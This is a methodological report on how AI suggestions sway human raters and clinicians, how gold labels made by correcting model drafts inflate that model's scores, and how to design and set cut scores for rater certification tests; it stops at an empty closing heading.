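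False alarms had the opposite effect. With the tool, readers correctly cleared healthy cases that it had marked as suspicious 39% of the time, up from 21% without it. They may have found it easier to dismiss a visible mark than to search an image on which the tool had marked nothing. Eye tracking supports part of this explanation, since readers looked slightly less often, and for shorter periods, at the cases with missed cancers. But everyone used the tool in the second round, so practice or a change in caution between rounds could partly explain both results.

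Without the tool, readers cleared only 21% of the healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, which means that readers and the AI made many of the same mistakes. A project that counted every agreement with a wrong suggestion as over-reliance would therefore blame the tool for mistakes that readers also made without it.

### When following the model helps

A rater can over-rely on a model and still become more accurate overall. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, or bulges in arteries, in 20 brain scans, with and without an AI tool, at least four weeks apart. The tool's false alarms swayed the three inexperienced readers, who rated 19 of 30 falsely flagged spots as certainly harmless without the tool but only 7 with it. But the tool also helped them find all of the real aneurysms, up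 from 69%. The share of patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, though the difference wasn't statistically significant in this small study.

For the nine readers together, the detection rate rose from 88% to 97%, and the share of patients correctly cleared stayed at 79%. A clinic might reasonably accept some unnecessary follow-up scans in exchange for finding more aneurysms. Simple accuracy gives missed aneurysms and false alarms the same weight, so it isn't enough to make that choice.

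*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports similarly mixed effects. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a previously correct judgement in 7% of cases, but the experts did better overall with the AI. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make them more severe. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes another study, in which 12 radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support than without it.

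Explanations can help, even though they were harmful in the DeepMind experiment when the model was wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 difficult cases and randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four conditions. Those who saw a step-by-step explanation from GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI help. Accuracy rose by 5 points with a diagnosis that had little or no explanation and by 2.5 points with a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, but neither gain was statistically significant.

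Radiologists followed the model 30% of the time when its diagnosis and step-by-step explanation were both wrong, but 80% of the time when a wrong diagnosis headed a ranked list. Specialists may spot a bad medical argument more easily than crowdworkers spot a bad argument about an unfamiliar fact. The models also differed in accuracy. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the medical cases when it gave step-by-step explanations, while DeepMind's assistant was right on 60.5% of the low-confidence sentences. On DeepMind's full set, where the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, raters with AI help did better than those without it, but worse than the assistant alone.

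People often give good advice too little weight. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors with access scored lower than the model alone because they ignored or failed to use its good answers, a problem researchers call under-reliance.

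Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found that people relied too little on AI advice across ten datasets, which covered more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it correctly contradicted a person's wrong answer, the person adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of cases. When it contradicted a right answer, people kept their own answer in 80% of cases. Right advice contradicted people in 21% of all cases and wrong advice in 13%, so at these rates the advice corrects about 7 answers in every 100 and spoils about 3.

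Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI answer independently and, if they disagree, having a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer break the tie. Based on calculations from existing unaided answers, this method was more accurate in all ten datasets than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 points on average. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong, because people and the AI tended to find the same cases hard.

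The method is attractive for getting both accurate labels and independent human judgements, but it requires a second person for 22% to 49% of items. It also depends on people who can do the task alone, and it did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were barely better than chance.

Raters defer to advice from people as well as from AI. In British breast screening and many other programmes, two readers examine each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who were given an AI's opinion with those given a colleague's. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

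### What a project has to measure

To find out whether a model's suggestions help, a project needs the suggestion, the rater's final answer, a trusted gold label and some record of what raters would have answered alone. Without that record, the project can't tell whether a wrong final answer came from over-reliance on the model or from the rater's own mistake. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also requires the person's own prediction, so that researchers can compare the result with the best possible combination of human and AI information.

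There are several ways to get unaided answers. Raters can answer first and then see the suggestion, which makes every change visible. But answering first can itself reduce over-reliance, according to research cited by Jain and colleagues, so this test may underestimate over-reliance in a project that normally shows suggestions from the start. Judging the same items weeks apart, as Kim's readers did, avoids this problem, but some answers will change through ordinary inconsistency even without a suggestion. Randomly assigning raters to work with or without suggestions allows a clean comparison between groups, but can't show which individual answers the model changed.

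*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures, defines over-reliance as the number of right answers changed to wrong ones because of AI advice, divided by the number of items on which the person and the AI initially disagreed. In the 100-item example, this is 15 out of 26, or 58%. This figure depends partly on how often the model is wrong, so a more direct measure of how the rater responds to bad advice is to divide by the 18 items on which the rater was right and the model was wrong, which gives 83%.

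For numerical scores, a common measure is the weight of advice:

$$\frac{|\text{final score} - \text{initial score}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{initial score}|}$$

The review prints this fraction with the numerator and denominator swapped. A marker who first gives an essay 4, sees a suggested 8 and settles on 6 has a weight of 0.5. The weight measures how far the marker moved toward the suggestion, not whether the move improved accuracy. Changing the score from 4 to 6 makes the marker more accurate if the gold score is 6, but less accurate if it is 4.

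The project also needs enough of the model's errors. If the model is right 95% of the time, 200 random items will contain only about ten errors, too few to measure how a rater handles them. A test can include more errors on purpose, as an examination for over-reliance would, but it must then report results separately for right and wrong suggestions and weight them by how often each occurs in real work:

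$$\text{change in accuracy} = m \times \text{gain on right suggestions} - (1-m) \times \text{loss on wrong ones}$$

In DeepMind's second wave, showing raters the model's evidence, reasoning and judgements raised their accuracy by about 15 points when the model was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. At those rates, it would raise accuracy by about 12 points if the model were right 90% of the time and lower it by about 1 point if the model were right half the time. These are projections, and raters may trust a better model more, which could change the rates.

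A project with yes-or-no questions can save money on gold labels if raters record their answers before seeing the model's. Every switch to the model's answer then either corrects an error or introduces one, so experts need to check only a random sample of the switches. If more than half are corrections, the suggestions are helping. The experts should judge these items without seeing the model's answer, since otherwise the gold labels may repeat the model's errors.

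## Gold labels made by correcting a model's output

Projects that need thousands of gold labels often have a model draft them and pay people to correct the drafts. The corrected labels then become the standard for scoring models and raters. This usually saves time, but any model error that people miss stays in the gold labels and is treated as correct.

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, trace the practice to the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with grammatical labels. Its creators reported in 1993 that people who corrected a program's part-of-speech tags worked faster, agreed with each other more often (96.5% against 92.8%) and produced better labels than people who started from scratch. Projects for German, French, Arabic and many other languages adopted the method. However, some of the extra agreement arises only because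 two people who correct the same draft start with identical answers.

### How a model's errors become correct answers

Suppose a model drafts yes-or-no labels, and the people correcting them never change a right label but catch only a share *c* of the wrong ones. The model then disagrees with the finished gold set only where someone changed its label, so

$$\text{measured error} = c \times \text{true error}$$

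If the model is 90% accurate and people correct 60% of its errors, 4% of the gold labels will be wrong, and the model will be marked correct on all of them. The table compares this model with another model and a careful rater, whose errors are independent of those in the gold set.

| | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model that drafted the labels | 90% | 94% |
| Another model | 92% | 88.6% |
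| Careful rater | 97% | 93.2% |

The model that wrote the drafts ranks first, although it is the least accurate of the three. If the project trains its next model on these labels, that model may learn the remaining errors and repeat them in the next drafts.

The surviving errors will mostly be the ones that people find hard to spot. At the detection rates Beck and colleagues measured, people correcting a draft would miss about 9 of 50 misspelled figures and 35 of 50 figures that broke the task's definitions. The gold set would look tidy but still contain many conceptual errors. Beck and colleagues also cite a 2010 study in which errors were more systematic in corrected drafts and more random in labels made from scratch. Having more people correct the same draft therefore helps less than having more people label independently.

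### Two parsers and five students

Berzak and colleagues measured how much a model's draft labels can bias a gold set. They used two parsers, which are programs that analyse grammar, and 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. A parser labels each word with its part of speech, its head (the word it depends on) and its relation to that head, such as subject or object. The main score, labelled attachment, is the percentage of words for which both the head and the relation match the gold set.

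The raters were five MIT students with two months of training and several more months of practice on similar sentences. For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned four of the students one job each. One labelled the sentence from scratch, and a second corrected that work. A third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of another parser, RBG. Nobody correcting a draft knew whether a person or a program had written it. This produced three gold sets for the same sentences.

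| Source of the draft | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Turbo | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| RBG | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The two parsers score almost the same on the human-based set, but each beats the other by 3 to 4 points on the set made by correcting its own output. Each parser also scores 2 to 3 points higher on the other's set than on the human-based one. Both were trained on the same data and produced some of the same analyses, so a gold set based on one parser's output raised the other's score as well.

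Higher scores alone don't prove that the labels were worse, because a sentence can have more than one defensible analysis and a person correcting a draft may reasonably leave either in place. The fifth student therefore judged the words on which the gold sets differed, without knowing where each option came from. These judges preferred the human-based label in 61% to 64% of its disagreements with the Turbo set and 57% to 61% of those with the RBG set. All were statistically significant except the preference for part-of-speech tags against RBG.

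Correcting a model's output harmed the labels less than it distorted the scores. The human-based and Turbo sets had different heads for 444 words, and the judges preferred the human-based choice for 64% of them. If the judges were always right, the human-based set had about 124 more correct heads, or roughly 2% of all words. But Turbo's measured accuracy on heads was 4.6 points higher on the Turbo set than on the human-based set.

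The comparison also somewhat favored the human-based set, because two people worked on each of its sentences and only one on each parser draft. The Penn Treebank experiment had no second reader for labels made from scratch, which may help explain why it found corrected drafts better. The judges had also trained with the other students and settled disagreements with them in meetings, so they may have shared some of their habits.

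Most of the harm came from labels that only one parser proposed. When a student approved such a label, the judges preferred the human-based alternative 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers proposed the label, the preference was only 52% for parts of speech and for relations, indistinguishable from an even split, and 58% for heads, which was still significant. Berzak and colleagues conclude that predictions shared by the parsers do not significantly lower quality, which is fair for parts of speech and relations but too generous for heads.

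### Better labels, worse scores

Correcting a model's drafts doesn't always lower quality. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023), four people analysed Czech sentences, some from scratch and some by correcting a parser's output. Without other aids, labelled attachment was 95.0% for corrected drafts and 94.5% for work from scratch. The difference is well within the margin of error, which allows for a loss of about 1 point from correcting drafts, but not a large one. Work from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long on average, and people agreed with each other slightly more when they corrected drafts.

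The gold set in this study was also better protected than usual against parser errors. Two people had analysed each text from scratch and two had corrected the parser's draft. The people who wrote the guidelines then compared all four versions and settled the differences. A parser error could go unnoticed only if both people working from scratch had made it too. The parser had also scored about 91% on labelled attachment in earlier tests, so its drafts contained fewer errors to miss than those in Berzak and colleagues' experiment.

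*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) also found that suggestions raised agreement and accuracy. The raters weren't experts, but they rejected many wrong suggestions. For example, the model often labelled irrelevant tweets as comments on the topic, and raters corrected this mistake 99 times.

A corrected draft can be more accurate than labels made from scratch and still give an unfairly high score to the model that wrote it. In the earlier example, the corrected labels are 96% accurate, and the model scores 94% against them. A person who is right 95% of the time would have made a slightly less accurate gold set from scratch, and the model would have scored about 86% against it. Neither score is exactly right. Errors made independently of the models lower all of their scores, whereas errors left over from a draft raise the score of the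 model that wrote it. A project might sensibly use corrected drafts for training and a separate set for evaluation.

### Suggestions on a subjective task

Language models can now draft labels for tasks with no single right answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about vaccines and community support during the Covid-19 pandemic. Raters chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of friends and family. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme became a gold label if at least three chose it.

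Some raters worked alone, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama, either as text or already highlighted on the screen. Schroeder and colleagues then calculated each model's F1 against the resulting gold sets.

| | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's F1 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama's F1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4's labels also chosen by at least three of five raters | 40% | 81–87% |
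| GPT-4's labels also chosen by all five raters | 8% | 28–38% |

GPT-4's labels didn't change, so its F1 rose only because the gold labels had become more similar to them. Full agreement with GPT-4 was highest, at 38%, when its suggestions were already highlighted.

The suggestions would also have changed the conclusions of a study based on these labels. Working alone, raters found four quotes in which people based their vaccine decisions on data. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, they found 19, and the theme rose from the least common personal motivation to tied for second most common.

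The experiment doesn't show that the labels became less accurate, because the task was subjective and there were no expert labels to check against. Someone choosing from 20 themes can easily overlook one, so unaided raters may have missed some of the 15 extra quotes. For others, a plausible suggestion may have changed a rater's mind. Raters did about equally well on simple comprehension checks with and without suggestions, so they had not stopped reading. They reported more confidence with suggestions but didn't work any faster. Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might resist suggestions more than crowdworkers do.

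### Self-agreement when a model writes the drafts

Drafts can affect self-agreement too. In *Correction as Annotation*, Pizzorno (2026) built a parser for 160 inventories of goods from medieval Marseille, written in mixed Latin and Occitan. In each of nine rounds, Pizzorno corrected a parser's draft analyses of about 200 sentences, then trained the next parser on all the corrections so far. After 33 hours of correcting, the labelled attachment score had risen from 0.48 to 0.92.

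The inventories are so formulaic that 64 word sequences appeared in more than one round, giving 286 pairs of decisions to compare. Pizzorno chose the same part of speech 99.3% of the time, the same head every time and the same relation 99.65% of the time.

Pizzorno had no record of earlier decisions while correcting, but the parser had learned from most of them. If the parser proposed the earlier answer again, Pizzorno only had to accept it. A rater who approved every draft without reading it could also score close to 100%, as long as the parser analysed repeated phrases the same way each time.

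There is good evidence that Pizzorno did more than approve drafts. The parsers that drafted rounds two to four got only about 4% to 11% of prepositions right on the test sentences, but the corrected labels for common prepositions such as *de* and *in* are consistent in every round.

Pizzorno warns that the self-agreement figures are an upper bound, because exact repeats are the easiest cases to treat consistently. The figures show that one person applied the rules consistently, but not that a second person would have applied them the same way. Pizzorno estimates that a second annotator might disagree about a third of the final parser's remaining errors.

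The parser's score of 0.92 has a similar limitation. Pizzorno made the 200-sentence gold set by correcting a parser's output, so the score measures how well the final parser reproduces one person's corrected drafts.

A project could get a more informative self-agreement figure by counting only the repeats where the new draft contradicts the rater's earlier answer. It could also show some items again with no draft or a deliberately wrong one.

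Pizzorno also suggests using the share of draft labels that the rater changes to decide when to stop. This requires no gold set, but the share falls when a rater becomes less attentive as well as when the model improves. The share was also a poor guide to the parser's measured accuracy. The parser that drafted round five scored 0.70 on the test sentences, and Pizzorno changed the head or relation of 14% of the words it analysed. The parser that drafted round nine scored 0.92, and Pizzorno changed 18%. The rounds used different sentences, so this doesn't prove that errors survived in round five, but anyone who tracked only the correction rate would have missed most of the later improvement.

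### Labelling before seeing the model's answer

One remedy is to have raters answer before they see the model's answer. In *WhoSaidIt*, a study at the language-learning company Duolingo (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), one rater per language labelled short texts in 11 languages without seeing any model's output. The raters decided whether each text suggested that the speaker was, for example, an adult, a parent or a vegetarian. A senior expert then made random checks and reviewed selected cases in which the rater and a model disagreed.

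Gao and colleagues chose this order to reduce anchoring but didn't test it against the reverse. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their answers afterwards. They took no longer than the others, but because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, those who saw its answers from the start did marginally better. For a gold set that will be used to score the model, independence is usually worth a small loss of accuracy like this one.

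A model can still influence the gold set in other ways. At Duolingo, experts refined the guidelines using GPT-4o's summaries of patterns in earlier labels. The team also deliberately included many texts for which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels differed from the earlier ones, then tested Claude on the finished set. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this may be circular and advise caution with Claude's scores.

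Reviewing disagreements can also favor the model. If an expert reviews only the yes-or-no labels on which the rater and the model disagree, every label the expert changes becomes the model's label. These changes can only raise the model's measured accuracy, even when the expert is wrong. Random checks help because they include items on which the rater and the model made the same mistake.

A second person who hasn't seen either answer could settle the disagreements, as in the tie-breaking method that Berger and colleagues propose. Suppose the model and both people are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no items, and their errors are independent. The resulting gold labels would be 97% accurate, and the model would score 91%, only 1 point above its true accuracy. The second person would judge 18% of the items. In practice, many of the same items are hard for both people and models, so the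 gold labels would be less accurate and the model's score more inflated.

### Drafts from several models

Berzak and colleagues propose that people review drafts only where several parsers agree and label the rest from scratch. Their two parsers gave the same head and relation to 87% of words, leaving about 13% to label from scratch. They didn't test this method. It would avoid the most harmful errors in their experiment, but not errors that the parsers share.

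Those shared errors may be a bigger problem with language models. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 and Llama matched each other better (F1 of 0.62) than either matched the unaided raters (0.47 and 0.44). The raters' own inconsistency could explain part of that gap. But if the models both apply the labels in a way that people don't, their agreement is a poor reason to skip independent labelling. Models trained on different data may share fewer errors, although a project would still need human labels to check this.

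A project can also give each rater a draft from a different model and have someone settle the differences. This exposes errors that only one model makes, which would go unnoticed if every rater corrected the same draft.

### A sample labelled from scratch

The most useful safeguard is a random sample that people label without drafts, and the project can still use drafts for everything else. If the model scores much higher on the corrected labels than on the sample labeled without drafts, the drafts have probably inflated its score. Schroeder and colleagues' control group served this purpose and showed a gap of 0.32 in GPT-4's F1.

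The sample of untouched items doesn't have to be very large. If a model scores 94% on a large corrected set and 90% on 500 untouched items, the margin of error on the lower score is about 2.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With only 200 untouched items, the margin would be about 4.2 points, and chance might explain the gap.

Labels made from scratch also contain mistakes. Judging by the revised labels, Duolingo's original raters were usually right when they marked an attribute, but for many attributes they missed around half the cases. This overstates how much they missed in ordinary work, because the revised set deliberately included many disputed texts. But a model scored on a sample labeled from scratch could still lose points for correctly marking an attribute that the raters missed.

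A project can compare the two methods by having people label a sample from scratch and also correct a model's draft of it. An expert who doesn't know which version is which can then judge the differences, as Berzak and colleagues' fifth student did. If the expert mostly prefers the labels made from scratch, the draft has misled the people who corrected it. If the expert mostly prefers the corrected draft, the labels made from scratch need repair before anyone uses them to score models or raters.

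## How to build a certification test for raters

The builders of a certification test first have to state what passing allows a rater to do. A rater who will label items alone needs a stricter test than one whose vote will be combined with four others. In the teaching module *Setting Passing Scores*, Cizek (1996) advises builders to ask first whether they need a pass mark at all. Zieky and Perie write in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* that if passing unqualified people did no harm, the best policy would be to pass everyone.

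Suppose a company wants raters to check the factual claims in a chatbot's answers and mark each one accurate or inaccurate. The next step is to list what these raters must be able to do. Joe, Tocci and colleagues (2013) describe in *Foundations of Observation* how their team built tests for people who score videos of classroom teaching. They start from the competencies the job requires and test only what the training has covered. For fact-checkers, the list might include claims about numbers, claims about who said what, and claims that used to be true. It should also include likely errors, such as trusting the first search result, and should separate marking false claims accurate from marking true claims inaccurate, because the two mistakes do different amounts of harm.

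### Choosing items that defeat shortcuts

A random sample of ordinary work makes a poor test. If 90% of a chatbot's claims are fine, a candidate who answers "fine" every time scores 90%.

*Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (Morinaga, Saito and colleagues, 2020) used an entry test that workers could not pass by always giving the more common answer. The crowdworkers checked pictures of cows for a balloon-like membrane that appears during calving. Only 372 of the 2,000 pictures showed one, so a worker who always answered "no" would have been right 81% of the time. The entry test had five pictures with the membrane and five without, and workers needed eight correct answers to pass. Always answering "no" would score five, and a worker guessing at random would pass about 5% of the time.

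A balanced test can still pass a candidate who copies an AI model's answers. The candidate gets the same score as the model, so copying a model that is right on 90% of the items earns 90%. If the model gets half the items wrong, copying it earns only 50%. The other half should be items the model gets right, so that a candidate who always contradicts the model also scores 50%.

The company can combine the two precautions by sorting claims into four groups, based on whether the claim is accurate and whether an AI fact-checker judges it correctly. The last column gives one candidate's results.

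| Claim | AI checker | Share of ordinary work | Items in test | Candidate's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Right | 84% | 25 | 24 |
| Accurate | Wrong | 6% | 25 | 20 |
| Inaccurate | Right | 6% | 25 | 22 |
| Inaccurate | Wrong | 4% | 25 | 15 |

The candidate scores 81%, but this isn't an estimate of their accuracy at work, where hard claims are much rarer. To estimate that, multiply the accuracy in each group, *a<sub>k</sub>*, by the group's share of ordinary work, *w<sub>k</sub>*, and add up the results:

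$$a = \sum_k w_k a_k = 0.84 \times 0.96 + 0.06 \times 0.80 + 0.06 \times 0.88 + 0.04 \times 0.60 = 0.93$$

The reweighted figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, compared with 5 for 100 random claims, because the 25 easiest items carry most of the weight. It also rewards shortcuts, since the copier and the person who always answers "accurate" would each be right on 90% of ordinary claims. The company should therefore use the reweighted figure to predict ordinary accuracy and the four separate scores to decide who passes.

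This checker is wrong on 10% of claims, so experts would have to check about 500 claims to find 50 errors, and 5,000 if it were wrong on only 1%. Writing false claims on purpose takes less work, but invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

Some apparent model errors will really be errors in the gold labels. If 3% of the gold labels are wrong, independently of the checker's errors, the checker will disagree with the gold label on 12.4% of claims. The gold label will be wrong in more than a fifth of those disagreements, so experts should recheck every item chosen this way.

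Candidates may also use a different model from the one that supplied the errors. If a newer model correctly answers 60% of the items the old model got wrong and 95% of the other items, a candidate who copies its answers will score 78%. It helps to draw errors from several models and to rerun the test on new models when they come out.

Harder items may also select better raters. Morinaga and colleagues had a second, harder test on what the cows in a picture were doing.

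| Workers | Accuracy on the easy task | Accuracy on the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 91.3% | 64.5% |
| Passed the easy test | 93.2% | 71.7% |
| Passed the hard test | 96.4% | 76.1% |
| Held the platform's general badge for good workers | 94.4% | 52.8% |

The hard test worked best for both tasks. Morinaga and colleagues suggest such tests may partly measure diligence. But each group that passed a test had only 16 to 26 people per task, so a few unusually good workers could explain much of the difference. The badge results are a better reason for caution, because they show that a general mark of quality may be a poor guide to performance on a specialised task.

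### Gold labels and working conditions

Experts should label the items independently and write down their reasons before discussing them. The written reasons also help when a candidate who failed disputes an answer.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes choosing test questions whose answers are highly certain. Joe and colleagues similarly use borderline cases for training but not for certification. This is fair to candidates, but a test with only clear cases can't show how someone handles unclear ones. A project can separately include a few disputed items, accept any answer the experts found defensible, and check whether the candidate flags them as uncertain. For numerical scores, it can accept a range.

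The test should use the same guidelines, software, sources and time limits as the job. If raters will see an AI model's suggestions at work, part of the test should include suggestions, some of them wrong, and another part should not. Both parts are needed to identify candidates who are misled by the suggestions, such as one who catches 90% of false claims alone but only 50% when the model labels them accurate.

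A written quiz on the guidelines is useful but can't replace judging real items. *Consensus Guidelines for Improving Quality of Assessment and Training for Neuromuscular Diseases* (Duong, Krosschell and colleagues, 2021) recommends both for people who assess patients in clinical trials. These evaluators typically have to pass a quiz, and their scores must agree with an expert's to a level fixed in advance.

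### Scoring a profile

Two candidates with the same total score can need different treatment. In this example, each candidate judges 50 accurate and 50 inaccurate claims, and the test later repeats 30 of the 100 claims without warning. Only the first answer to a repeated claim counts towards accuracy.

| | Noisy rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate claims cleared | 40 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
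| Inaccurate claims caught | 40 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| **Total correct** | **80** | **80** |
| Claims marked inaccurate (should be 50) | 50 | 32 |
| Same answer on hidden repeats | 20 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The noisy rater makes both kinds of mistake equally often and changes a third of their answers, so a second reading would expose many of the errors. The lenient rater passes the same false claims each time and needs training on the kinds they miss.

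If 90% of the claims raters see at work are accurate, the lenient rater will be right 94% of the time and the noisy one 80%. But the lenient rater will miss 38% of the false claims, while the noisy rater will miss 20%. A company that hires raters mainly to catch false claims may prefer the noisy rater.

Numerical scores need a similar profile, with the average difference from the gold score as a measure of harshness. *How do raters learn to rate?* separately measured the agreement, consistency and severity of 30 novice essay raters in a university certification programme. *Reader Calibration and Its Potential Role in Equating* (Linacre, Marr and Myford, 1996) also treats severity and inconsistency as different ways essay readers can vary.

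Many certification tests give credit for scores within one point of the gold score. Joe and colleagues warn that this rewards "playing it safe". On a seven-point scale, a candidate who always gives a 4 gets credit whenever the gold score is 3, 4 or 5. If 70% of the test items fall in that range, the candidate scores 70% without judging anything. If the test has equal numbers of items at every level, the candidate scores 43%.

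Joe and colleagues therefore recommend requiring some exact matches as well. For one four-point scale, candidates had to match the gold score at least half the time and be off by two or more points at most a quarter of the time. Candidates can also explain some of their scores. This helps show whether a right answer was a guess, but someone qualified has to mark the explanations.

### How many items?

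Even a well-chosen set of items can pass the wrong people if it is too short. For a rater with true accuracy *a* on this kind of item, the chance of getting at least *c* of *n* independent items right is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=c}^{n} \binom{n}{k} a^k (1-a)^{n-k}$$

With 20 items and a cut score of 16, a rater who is right 70% of the time has a 24% chance of passing. If the rater gets three attempts with fresh items and doesn't improve between them, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.76³, or 56%. With 100 items and a cut score of 80, the same rater has about a 2% chance of passing on one attempt.

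| True accuracy | 20 items, one attempt | 20 items, three attempts | 100 items, one attempt | 100 items, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 15% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 70% | 24% | 56% | 2% | 5% |
| 80% | 63% | 95% | 56% | 91% |
| 90% | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A longer test doesn't help much with raters whose accuracy is at the cut score, because they pass about half the time however long the test is.

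A single rater's result should come with a confidence interval. For a score of *p* on *n* items, the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples and high scores, is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A rater who gets 16 of 20 right has an interval from 58% to 92%, and one who gets 80 of 100 right has an interval from 71% to 87%. Neither result shows that the rater's true accuracy is at least 80%. If a project wants raters of exactly 80% accuracy to pass no more than 5% of the time, it needs a cut score of 87 out of 100. A rater who is right 90% of the time would then fail about one time in eight.

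Separate minimums for each kind of error make shortcuts harder but also fail more good raters. The lenient rater would have a better than even chance of reaching 80 out of 100 again, but less than a 1% chance of passing if the test required 40 of 50 on each kind of claim. Someone who is right 85% of the time on both kinds would pass 77% of the time under separate minimums, down from 93% under a single total. Zieky and Perie recommend separate minimums when strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. That is true of catching false claims and clearing true ones, so separate minimums are probably worth the extra failures. A minimum for every topic usually isn't worthwhile, because each topic would have too few items.

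### Setting the cut score

No calculation can determine the correct cut score. Cizek distinguishes the performance standard, the lowest level of skill adequate for a purpose, from the cut score that represents it on a particular test. Choosing the standard requires judgement, but evidence can help test designers find the score that matches it.

In the **Angoff method**, a panel of experts imagines raters who are only just good enough. For each item, every panelist estimates the share of these borderline raters who would get it right. The sum of a panelist's estimates is that panelist's cut score, and the final cut score is the average across the panel. If five panelists' estimates for a 100-item test add up to 78, 79, 82, 85 and 86, the final cut score is 82.

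The spread of the panelists' cut scores gives some idea of the uncertainty. Ricker uses their standard deviation, which is 3.5 points here and describes how much individual panelists differ. The uncertainty in their average is smaller, at 3.5/√5, or 1.6 points, but only if the panelists are a random sample of suitable experts who judged independently. Zieky and Perie suggest 10 to 15 panelists, who explain their highest and lowest estimates to one another and can then revise them. This discussion may correct misunderstandings, but it also makes a narrower spread weaker evidence of a good cut score.

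The main weakness of the Angoff method is that people find it hard to imagine how borderline raters would perform. Zieky and Perie advise checking the result against real scores. If the panel expects borderline raters to get 82 items right and only two of 40 experienced raters reach that score, the panel has probably overestimated the borderline rater, although the gold labels or guidelines may also be at fault.

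The **contrasting groups method** uses real people. Judges who don't know the test scores sort raters into qualified and unqualified, based on their work. The builders then look at the share of qualified raters at each score. Here are some invented results for 160 raters:

| Test score | Qualified | Unqualified | Share qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75–79 | 14 | 26 | 35% |
| 80–84 | 22 | 18 | 55% |
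| 85–89 | 28 | 12 | 70% |
| 90–94 | 34 | 6 | 85% |

If wrong passes and wrong failures are equally bad, the cut score belongs where half the raters are qualified, which is around 80. If a wrong pass costs *C<sub>p</sub>* and a wrong failure costs *C<sub>f</sub>*, passing someone with probability *q* of being qualified costs (1 − *q*)*C<sub>p</sub>* on average, and failing them costs *qC<sub>f</sub>*. Passing is therefore the better choice when

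$$q > \frac{C_p}{C_p + C_f}$$

This gives 67% when a wrong pass is twice as bad as a wrong fail and 75% when it is three times as bad, which are the figures in Zieky and Perie's primer. In the table, the cut score would rise to about 85 at 67% and about 90 at 75%.

The best cut score also depends on who applies. If a new advertisement attracted twice as many unqualified candidates at every score, the share of candidates who are qualified would fall to 38% at scores of 80–84 and 54% at 85–89. If passing an unqualified candidate is as bad as failing a qualified one, the cut score should then be about 85, even though the test and the job are the same.

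The biggest difficulty is finding groups of raters whose quality is known. *Qualifying Essay Readers for an Online Scoring Network (OSN)* compared experienced and inexperienced essay readers, and concluded that a certification test could reasonably require readers to score within one point of the established score about 90% of the time. But after training, a significant proportion of the inexperienced readers were as accurate as the experienced ones, so experience was only a rough guide to quality. Sorting raters by how well they agree with colleagues would be worse, because any mistakes they share would become part of the standard.

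Making the test longer can reduce both the share of good raters who fail and the share of poor raters who pass, whereas moving the cut score reduces one and increases the other. Suppose good raters are right 90% of the time and poor ones 75%. With 20 items and a cut score of 17, 13% of the good raters fail and 23% of the poor ones pass. With 100 items and a cut score of 84, both figures are about 2%.

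### Trying the test out

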